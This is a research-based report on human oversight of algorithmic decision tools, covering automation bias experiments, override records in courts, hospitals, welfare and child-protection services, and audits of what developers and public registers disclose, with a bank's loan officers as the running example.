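| Design features that make people think before accepting advice | 199 people replacing ingredients in meals | Less reliance on wrong advice than with simple explanations |
| A warning that the system can make errors | 93 people selecting job candidates | More checking |
| A reminder that the person is responsible for the decision | The same 93 people | No significant effect |
| One overall score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality | The same 93 people | No significant change in decision quality, but less checking |
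| Feedback meant to adjust people's trust | 160 students managing simulated uncrewed vehicles | No better at recognising wrong advice |

Buçinca and colleagues ran the ingredient experiment in 2021. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others, and participants generally preferred the simpler system, even though it helped them less. A developer that chose a screen design by asking loan officers which one they liked could therefore pick the worse one.

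The best-known way to make people think is to ask them to decide before they see the machine's answer, but the evidence for it is mixed. Romeo and Conti report that in experiments on judging a defendant's guilt, wrong AI advice did more damage when it came before people had formed their own view. Jackson and colleagues found only one study in their review that compared the two orders, and its clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

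These findings are consistent with each other if deciding first makes people stick to their own answers, right or wrong. That protects them from a system's mistakes but also stops them from learning from it. The better the system is compared with the reviewer, the more accuracy they lose this way. A further reason for loan officers to record a provisional decision is that it gives the bank evidence of whether the score changed the officer's mind, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

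The results on warnings explain why "you are responsible for the final decision" is a weak sentence to put in a manual. It gives an officer a reason to worry without identifying what to worry about. The warning about errors did better. It increased checking, but checking is only useful if the officer knows what a mistake looks like. Romeo and Conti also cite a caution that such warnings may fail with people who aren't familiar with AI tools.

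A little training could even be harmful. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 people classified aeroplanes with AI recommendations. Those who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject the advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew the most used it appropriately. The researchers did not assign people's knowledge at random, so this doesn't prove that a short course would make sceptics rely on AI too much. Jackson and colleagues report that knowledge of AI had no effect on clinicians' performance in one study and harmed it in another.

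Jackson and colleagues found that subject experts generally accept AI advice less often than novices. Two studies found experts less likely to follow the advice when it was wrong, but experts also reject more good advice. Nine studies found that AI helped experts and novices about equally, six that it helped novices more, and two that it helped experts more. A bank that wants its reviewers to catch errors should therefore probably assign experienced lenders to the job before paying for a course on how neural networks work.

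### From the laboratory to the loan desk

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made 12 choices and earned about five euros, whereas a loan officer reviews files all year for an employer, with consequences for everyone involved. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how decisions changed over time. Twelve used simulated AI systems, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance. People at work could do better than these volunteers because they learn how a system behaves and face consequences for their decisions, or worse because they get tired and have more files to review.

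The error rate is just as artificial. In the two trials with planted mistakes in ChatGPT's advice, half the recommendations in the faulty set were wrong. A physician who notices one bad recommendation in six has good reason to check the rest. An officer whose software is right 98 times in 100 gets very little practice at finding errors and, as the arithmetic shows, can do a lot of damage by looking for them too eagerly. The radiologists worked with GPT-4 and the dermatologists with answers from Llama-4 Scout. The problem is more pressing with current systems, whose mistakes are likely to be fewer and harder to spot.

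The largest gap in the evidence is that few experiments have tested whether written instructions for use change what people do. Almost all of these experiments tested something shown on a screen next to the decision. The laws also rely on these instructions, which an officer might read once during training and never open again.

The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, which resembled a line from a manual, did not make people more sceptical of the discriminatory model than of the fair one. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. In 2022, Dikmen and Burns had 40 university students evaluate loans and gave some of them knowledge about lending alongside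 the AI's output. Romeo and Conti cite this study as evidence that knowledge of the field protects against automation bias. The sample was small and limited to students, but the study suggests that instructions should include more information about borrowers and less about algorithms.

None of these experiments tested a page as specific as "the score is too low for many self-employed applicants, so read their accounts first". Such a page might work better than a general warning, because the officer would know which scores to doubt and what to do about them.

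A developer could find out fairly cheaply by recruiting 60 loan officers, giving 30 of them the instruction sheet, and asking all 60 to review the software's recommendations on 100 old loans whose outcomes the bank knows. The sample would leave out people the bank refused, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid, but would still show how officers treat good borrowers with bad scores. If the software were wrong on 10% of the files, each group would review 300 wrong recommendations and 2,700 correct ones.

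Suppose officers without the sheet corrected 40% of the errors and wrongly overrode 5% of the correct recommendations, while officers with it corrected 50% and wrongly overrode 6%. The sheet would have led to 30 more corrections, and the developer could truthfully advertise a 25% improvement in error detection. But total wrong decisions would have fallen only from 315 to 312, still more than the 300 the software would have made without review.

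## Records of systems in use: how often people override, and with what result

Records from police forces, courts, welfare agencies and hospitals cover many thousands of real decisions. In these records, the override rate (the share of outputs that people change or ignore) ranges from almost zero for some systems to more than 90% for others. Banks rarely publish how their loan officers treat a score.

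### Systems that people seldom override

In Australian aged care, the rules keep the override rate low. Assessors visit older people at home and enter information about their mobility, memory and daily life into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sorts each person into one of eight funding classes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025) confirms that an algorithm makes this decision for ongoing home support. Assessors may change the result only in a few predefined circumstances, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Early guidance described an override function for assessors, but the department removed it before the tool went live in November 2025, Lauren Liao of the website Aged Care Guide reports.

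The department has since let assessors reopen and amend an assessment. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* distinguishes this from overruling the tool. Amending helps if an assessor recorded someone's mobility wrongly. But if the answers are right and the algorithm gives them too little weight, the assessor can get a better result only by entering a false answer. HelloCare (2026) reported that a bill to restore the override was before parliament in June.

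Polish job centres used a profiling system between 2014 and 2019, according to the digital rights publication GISWatch. Staff interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and the software gave every entry 0 to 8 points. The total determined the person's profile and the help they could apply for. The German research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and that the rules made it difficult to change anyone's profile.

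Many clerks in Poland did not agree with the profiles, so agreement does not fully explain why they seldom changed them. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Following the software also did not guarantee that a clerk was following the law. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the Polish rules and the algorithm that was supposed to apply them.

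Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will suffer more. Officers answer a questionnaire, and the tool returns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Police train officers to overrule the tool when the evidence contradicts its score, but they accept the score about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report. VioGén was still in use in 2024, with a caseload of 92,000, according to Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024).

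AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Later accounts that give the same figure may be repeating that study rather than newer data.

About 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of these two ratings. These figures show that many ratings were too low, but not how many of the errors an officer could have caught. Finding that out would require checking the files for warning signs, such as a recent threat, that the officer saw but the score did not take into account. Interpreting the 55 killings also requires knowing what share of all assessed women received those ratings. If that share were 80%, compared with 56% of the women killed, the tool would still have been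 picking out some of the women in most danger.

### Systems that people override most of the time

Hospital software that warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions has the opposite record. Much of it follows fixed rules instead of learning from past cases, but a doctor facing a warning has much the same choice as a loan officer facing a score. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts.

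Doctors sometimes override an alert without disagreeing with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, doctors explained that they planned to measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. A log that recorded only "overridden" would have made all of these look like rejections.

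The design of the software can also change the rate. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that software at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital flagged as faulty in 2024. The software treated them in three ways:

| Level of alert | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share issued in the end |
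|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write a reason | 68,341 | 46% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 3% |

Doctors had revised some of the issued prescriptions, and the three levels probably covered different kinds of mistake. Even so, a hospital could lower its override rate by turning reminders into mandatory alerts, without making any doctor better at recognising a bad prescription.

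### Equal rates, unequal quality

Override rates are a poor measure of quality. The clearest evidence comes from a study of American outpatients between 2009 and 2011 by Nanji and colleagues, included in the review by Poly and colleagues. Doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Expert reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. At these rates, doctors would have wrongly dismissed about 62 of every 1,000 allergy alerts and 686 of every 1,000 kidney alerts.

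Even a very high override rate can be reasonable if most alerts are false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time, but would also dismiss every alert about a patient who was developing sepsis.

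A low override rate is just as ambiguous. A loan officer who accepts 98% of scores may have read every file and found errors in 2% of them, or may have read none and overridden 2% by mistake.

### Whether judges' overrides were right

Courts lack the same kind of evidence as banks. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way around this problem, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city on the American east coast between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and could override the recommendation.

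The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. To find out whether they were right, the researchers relied on the fact that the court's shift system assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The method has three steps:

1. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Their cases show how often that whole group misses court or is arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extrapolated from the most lenient ones.
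2. For each judge, the researchers found the score at which the algorithm would have released the same share of defendants.
3. They subtracted the algorithm's misconduct rate from the judge's.

In symbols, the effect of judge *j*'s discretion is

Δ*M*(*j*) = *M*(*j*) − *M*(*algorithm, at judge j's release rate*)

A positive result means the judge chose worse than the algorithm. Comparing the two at the same release rate avoids penalizing a judge simply for being lenient.

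A bank could make the same calculation. Suppose a loan officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them default, a rate of 7.5%. If only 40 of the 800 applicants with the highest scores would have defaulted, a rate of 5%, the officer's overrides raised the default rate by 2.5 percentage points.

The judges raised misconduct by 2.4 points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges overrode it about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them from override rates alone.

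These results cover one city and one narrow legal aim. An arrest is also an imperfect measure of misconduct, because it depends partly on where the police patrol. The city stopped using the tool in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Many American states still used algorithms to predict defendants' behaviour before trial in January 2025, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

### A fault that tested the staff

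A much more encouraging record comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used county records on a family to calculate risk scores from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the screen marked the case "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

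For some time, a fault fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so staff saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the model should have produced, using 11,802 reports to the hotline.

Staff investigated 66% of the reports marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at recognising errors when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second, which suggests that the hotline staff had recognised a real need.

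The result is good, but more than half of the mistaken "mandatory" labels still led to an investigation. Many of those families, though, may have been close to the threshold. The study also counts a score as wrong only if the computer miscalculated it, so it doesn't show whether staff could tell when a correctly calculated score was a bad prediction.

That probably explains much of the contrast with the judges. The hotline staff could open the original records and see a family history that the model had read as zero. The judges had to predict what a stranger would do over the following months, and do it more accurately than a statistical model. Loan officers face both kinds of error, and a bank should expect them to be much better at correcting wrong data, such as a deposit that appears on a bank statement but is missing from the model's inputs, than at improving on the model's predictions.

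### What a bank should measure instead

The bank has to check accuracy first, in agreements as well as overrides. If an officer changes five decisions in 100 and the bank reviews only those, it will miss any errors that automation bias caused in the other 95. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements for this reason. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the score or the first officer's answer. The experts in the hospital studies were less independent, because they knew that a doctor had overridden the alert and judged whether the doctor's stated reason was acceptable. Their close agreement with each other doesn't prove they were right.

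The bank should then break the results down by group. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Overall accuracy could look fine even if loan officers approve low-scoring applicants of one nationality and not another. Differences in raw override rates can mislead, though. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about how patients' genes affect their response to painkillers. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of their alerts, and rheumatologists overrode 57%.

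The painkiller study doesn't show which group was right, because the two groups treat very different patients. To avoid the same problem, a bank should compare officers' decisions on similar files.

Time per case is useful only for identifying reviews that were too short to be adequate. Nobody can read a 60-page application in 20 seconds, but an officer who keeps it open for half an hour may not be reading it.

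Appeals are useful only if people know there is a decision to appeal. In Spain, 35% of women know their VioGén score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, so a small number of complaints would prove little. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 20 appeal and 12 win. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 60% success rate doesn't mean that 600 refusals were wrong. The bank could find out more by reviewing a random sample of 100 of the other 980 refusals.

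### Working conditions

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An Australian assessor may meet the last three but be unable to help because they lack the power to change the outcome. Most overseers formally have that power, and how well they use it depends heavily on their working conditions.

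*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose software produced 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four significant alerts per admission. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%. Developers can help by raising thresholds, silencing repeats and telling customers how many alerts to expect at each setting. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found in 2026 that blocking repeats for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of sepsis alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

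The developer also chooses what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond in time. In Shanghai, a pharmacist who was online had 30 seconds to review a doctor's reasons for ignoring a warning. If the pharmacist didn't respond, the software issued the prescription. Pharmacists ran out of time in 295 of 1,384 reviews. A developer can make the software wait for a response, but only the hospital can employ enough pharmacists to prevent long delays.

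**The duty to justify.** Making disagreement harder than agreement doesn't always stop people from disagreeing. Allegheny's staff overrode about a third of "mandatory" labels even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. In Shanghai, doctors who disagreed with a warning had to write a reason, and the hospital issued 97% of the prescriptions that came with a reason. Either most of the reasons were good or writing any reason was enough to get a prescription issued. Tang and colleagues did not have independent experts check the flagged prescriptions, so we can't tell which from their figures.

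A developer can build a screen that asks officers for a short reason whatever they decide, but the bank has to give them time to write it, and the developer can't make anyone read it.

**Fear of blame.** Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges who release someone on an algorithm's advice have less reason to fear blame if the release goes wrong. Pressure from voters can push judges toward detention instead. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct by defendants.

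In both cases the judges were responding to who would take the blame, which has nothing to do with whether the recommendation was right. A developer can help a little by publishing the system's known errors, because an officer who approves a self-employed applicant can then point to a documented weakness. But only the bank can promise not to punish an officer for a reasonable override that ends in a default.

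**Facts the system lacks.** Allegheny's staff had heard the call and could search the county's records. They had also learned the job before the county introduced the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. A developer can keep the original data one click from the score and list the information the model doesn't use. The bank has to give officers access to the rest of the file and train new officers on applications without scores.

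Extra facts can also make decisions worse. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the successful ones attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful ones attached far more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher on low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. "Use your professional judgement" is therefore poor advice for a manual. A developer could instead list the omitted facts that predict repayment, such as a signed contract for a new job, and warn officers against relying on those that don't.

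### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let the agencies and companies responsible avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which individual overseers become scapegoats for failures of design or management.

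In the loan example, a developer sells a model that underrates self-employed people and instructs loan officers to check every score. An officer with 80 files a day misses one. The developer cites its instructions, the bank blames the officer, and the model stays in use.

Green wants to shift the burden to institutions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

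One reply is that institutions can test oversight before relying on it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests, in which researchers record whether overseers monitoring a system for a set period notice errors, step in and correct them. The possibility of such tests answers the claim that oversight rules must be empty, but it hardly rebuts Green, who asks for the same kind of evidence. It remains unclear whether institutions will run the tests and what they will do if the overseers fail.

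The bail record strongly supports Green's first point, but the Allegheny record is evidence against generalizing it. Staff there who had good information and relevant experience did catch errors, so human override can be useful. Removing it can leave errors uncorrected. In Australia, according to The Medical Republic, the tool has rated some people as needing less support than they were already receiving, and assessors who saw the mistake could not correct it.

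Testing is also much easier for some systems than for others. A hospital can ask two pharmacists to review 200 overrides and get a fairly clear answer within weeks. The bail study averaged about 610 cases per judge, and its estimates were still generally too imprecise to identify which individual judges were good. A small bank with three loan officers couldn't reliably measure the accuracy of their predictions, though it could plant errors in old files and see whether the officers noticed them.

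Green's second point is harder to answer, because an institution that already has a human in the loop may see little reason to test anything. From 2018, Eticas repeatedly offered Spain's interior ministry a free, confidential audit of VioGén. The ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it, so Eticas audited the system from outside by reverse engineering it. Green proposes making evidence a condition of adoption, which would prevent institutions from avoiding such tests.

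Even a system that passed a test before adoption would need to be tested again. In April 2024, pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital corrected the software's rules on children's doses of a common nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the hospital stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December.

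## Audits and surveys: what developers in fact document

An overseer needs to know where a system tends to go wrong, and the developer is usually best placed to say. Outsiders rarely see the instructions that a bank gets with its loan software, so researchers have mostly counted what developers publish. Three recent studies come closest to covering what an overseer needs:

- Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, examined the public summaries of AI medical devices that the FDA cleared between 2021 and 2025.
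- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards, the short standard descriptions that developers publish with their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.
- Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These companies make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other developers build products.

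| What an overseer needs to know | Closest item in the studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When the system fails | Limitations, in model cards | Often mentioned, rarely described in depth (*AI Transparency Atlas*) |
| When the system fails | Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 of 13 companies (Wan and colleagues) |
| How to interpret an output | Interpretability, in model cards | Absent from over 80% (*AI Transparency Atlas*) |
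| How to interpret an output | Explanation features, in device summaries | 18 of 519 summaries (Salih and colleagues) |
| When not to use the system | Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | 13 of 13 companies (Wan and colleagues) |
| How to override it | None | Not counted |

The perfect score for prohibited uses is of limited value, because a company can ban customers from using its model for fraud without telling a loan officer which honest applicants the model misjudges.

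None of the three studies counted instructions for overriding a system. Wan and colleagues include an "oversight mechanism" indicator, but it covers whether an internal or external body reviews a model before release. How often developers explain how to override their systems therefore remains unknown, even though the AI Act will require them to describe oversight measures.

### Medical devices

To get FDA clearance for a device, a company submits a summary of the device's purpose and testing, which the FDA publishes. Salih and colleagues used software to search 1,105 of these summaries for words such as "explainability", "usability" and "bias". Seven researchers then judged whether each mention was real evidence. For example, they distinguished a general reference to a usability standard from evidence about how clinicians work with the AI.

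They looked for evidence on six principles. Evidence on robustness, such as stress tests and performance on noisy data, appeared in 57.6% of the summaries they analysed. Usability appeared in 26.2%, traceability in 8.3% and explainability in 3.5%. No summary covered all six.

Even these low figures are inflated, because they exclude 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence. Across all 1,105 summaries, explainability falls to 1.6% and usability to 12.3%.

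Usability is the principle most closely related to override, since it covers how the device fits into a clinician's work. The share of summaries with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025. The share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5% over the same period, so companies were not reporting less on every principle.

The figures probably exaggerate how rare explanations are in clinical software as a whole. Some of the best-explained products can be exempt from device regulation because they explain themselves well, so they don't need an FDA summary. A device's manual may also contain a warning that its summary leaves out. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a device lacks a feature or the company just didn't report it.

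Most of the 18 devices with an explanation feature used generic visualisations, such as highlights on the part of an image that influenced the result. Visual explanations did not protect clinicians from biased advice in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

### Model cards and the transparency index

Model cards matter to a bank if its loan software contains somebody else's model. A developer that uses a downloaded model to read payslips may know little about the model's weaknesses beyond what is on the card.

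Over 90% of the cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. These details help an engineer choose a model and get it running, but they don't help anyone judge when to distrust the result.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found almost no documentation of caveats and recommendations in 378 cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which covered about 32,000 cards, found that developers completed the limitations section less often than other sections. When they did complete it, they wrote an average of 161 words in the top 1,000 cards, which is enough to explain, for example, that a model misreads handwritten payslips. The two studies used different samples and checklists, so they can't show whether documentation has improved.

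The companies behind the largest models are not much better. Their average score on the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two scores are not directly comparable, although Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents the drop as a worse result. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and added new companies. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and those companies scored about twice as high as the ones whose information the researchers had to find themselves.

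Some companies became less open about model versions. In 2024 Amazon promised to tell customers about new versions of its Titan text models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models, although its platform showed each model's lifecycle stage. At least five other companies also disclosed no such protocol. If the bank's software depends on one of these models, the developer may struggle to determine which version processed an applicant's payslip in May.

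Companies are also more willing to report what their models can do than what risks they pose. Twelve of the 13 released capability test results, but only four released risk test results when the model came out, and three disclosed how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that strong capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. If they are right, developers will probably not volunteer much detail about the conditions under which their systems fail.

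### Hiring audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and that they can request an alternative process, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

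Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found only 116 audits, in 44 reports, by early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They spent hundreds of hours searching because they could find no central collection kept by the city. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants.

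That difference doesn't prove that most large employers broke the law. Tracking software can be used just to store applications, and the city's rules apply only if an employer relies entirely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* explains that employers can stay outside the law by ensuring that managers play the predominant role.

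Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test. Researchers who searched for audits earlier called the result "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law doesn't cover its tool. Perversely, the law doesn't require an employer to publish anything about its software if the employer says its managers can freely reject the software's advice, even though those managers may need the information most.

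The published audits often lacked basic facts. In 62% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find which job the employer used the tool for, and in 86% they could not find the date of first use, which the law requires. Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. In some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Such an audit would pass a checklist that only required results to be present, but its figures don't measure how the tool treats people.

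Missing data can also change the meaning of real results. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing records could shift a group's selection rate:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ *selection rate* ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

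Here *n* is the number of known applicants from the group, *s* is the number selected and *x* is the number of applicants whose group is unknown.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, just high enough to avoid the warning. Another 20 applicants did not give their sex. Suppose all 20 were women. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 120 women and the ratio is 0.67. If it selected them all, it selected 60 of 120 women and the ratio is 1.

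In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption, or 28% if applicants with missing records resembled the others demographically. A reassuring ratio may therefore not deserve much confidence, though these figures only describe what could be true and don't show that the tools discriminated.

The city could have caught some of these problems, but the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement ineffective after examining the responsible department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department, DLA Piper reports.

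The first two years suggest that compulsory disclosure achieves little if employers decide whether they are covered and officials rarely check what employers publish. They are weak evidence that it can't work, because the department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

### Public registers of algorithms

The UK's register covers algorithms that public bodies use, including tools that interact with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. These bodies write the records, so the records show what the deployer knows as well as what the developer disclosed.

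The register opened as a voluntary scheme in 2021 and had fewer than ten records in 2022. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024 (Pi, Li and Singh, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, 2026). By May 2025 it had 59 records, 53 of them less than a year old (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026) gives a total of 125.

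Requiring departments to write records seems to have worked, though slowly and with a lot of help. Departments first had to find their own algorithms, and Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* describes staff sifting through large amounts of data. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that officials offered public bodies support sessions on mapping their tools and writing records. Some of the growth in the number of records probably also reflects wider use of algorithms.

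Nobody outside the organisation has to verify a record, and organisations face no formal penalty for leaving a tool out. Each organisation decides which changes are important enough to report. Pi and colleagues contrast this with China, where companies must register public-facing AI services before launch and regulators can block those that fail to comply. China's register had 5,822 entries by November 2025. Regulators receive detailed security assessments, but the public sees little more than each algorithm's name, owner, type and purpose. It is unclear whether officials can check so much technical material.

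Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records from registers covering 72 countries. They sorted the registers' questions into 23 subjects. Every register gave the system's name and the organisation responsible. Only the US and Dutch registers had a field for risks, and only the US register had one for appeals.

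This count may miss information that organisations record under other headings, since Pi and colleagues found impact assessments and risk-reduction measures in UK records. It also treats several questions about human review as one subject. For example, an organisation might record that an official makes the final decision, but not when that official should reject the algorithm's advice.

A longer form does not guarantee more information. The US federal register covers 21 of the 23 subjects, but agencies completed on average only 54.9% of the available fields, and few filled in the field on appeals. The UK's records were almost entirely complete, but nobody independently checks the answers.

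### Whether anyone uses the documents

Even good instructions don't help if the bank files them away after buying the software. The studies of device summaries, hiring audits and registers examined the documents but not how people used them, so they can't show whether any loan officer, doctor or recruiter changed a decision because of one.

There is much less evidence about readers. The Government Digital Service lists a March 2026 evaluation of whether the UK's records improve public understanding and trust, but gives no results. Pi and colleagues cite a case in which civil society groups used the records to investigate government algorithms, but campaigners with time to study a register are in a very different position from an official with 80 files to review.

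The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed, who asked for more guidance on overriding, are much more like loan officers. They would probably use specific instructions if they had them, although people often ask for guidance and then ignore it.

Information is also hard to get from suppliers and customers. In an interview study that Gerchick and colleagues cite, auditors had trouble getting the data they needed to test hiring tools. A small bank with no right to inspect its supplier's records may well have more trouble. IBM and the AI company Writer told Wan and colleagues that they lacked information from deployers about how much customers used their models and for what.

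A bank could at least test its own staff by asking each loan officer which applicants the software scores badly, what a score of 0.86 means and who can stop the system. If most officers don't know answers that are in the instructions, the bank has found a problem that counting published documents could not reveal.

### The developers' side

Developers have several reasons for disclosing less than overseers might want, and some of these reasons are good.

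Google told Wan and colleagues that disclosing figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and training data, could help competitors copy its approach and attackers find weaknesses. It also worried that disclosures about training data could help people plant harmful material in that data. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect proprietary information.

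These are reasonable grounds for keeping a model's design secret, but not for withholding warnings about whom it misjudges. Some companies do describe sensitive matters in general terms. Eight of the 13, including Google and Anthropic, explained how they protect their models from theft.

Security is a stronger argument when people could use the information to cheat. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* gives harm to law enforcement, damage to commercial interests and "gaming" as reasons not to publish information. But security is only a reason to limit who receives the information. A developer can still document what triggers a fraud alert and share it in confidence with a lender's staff.

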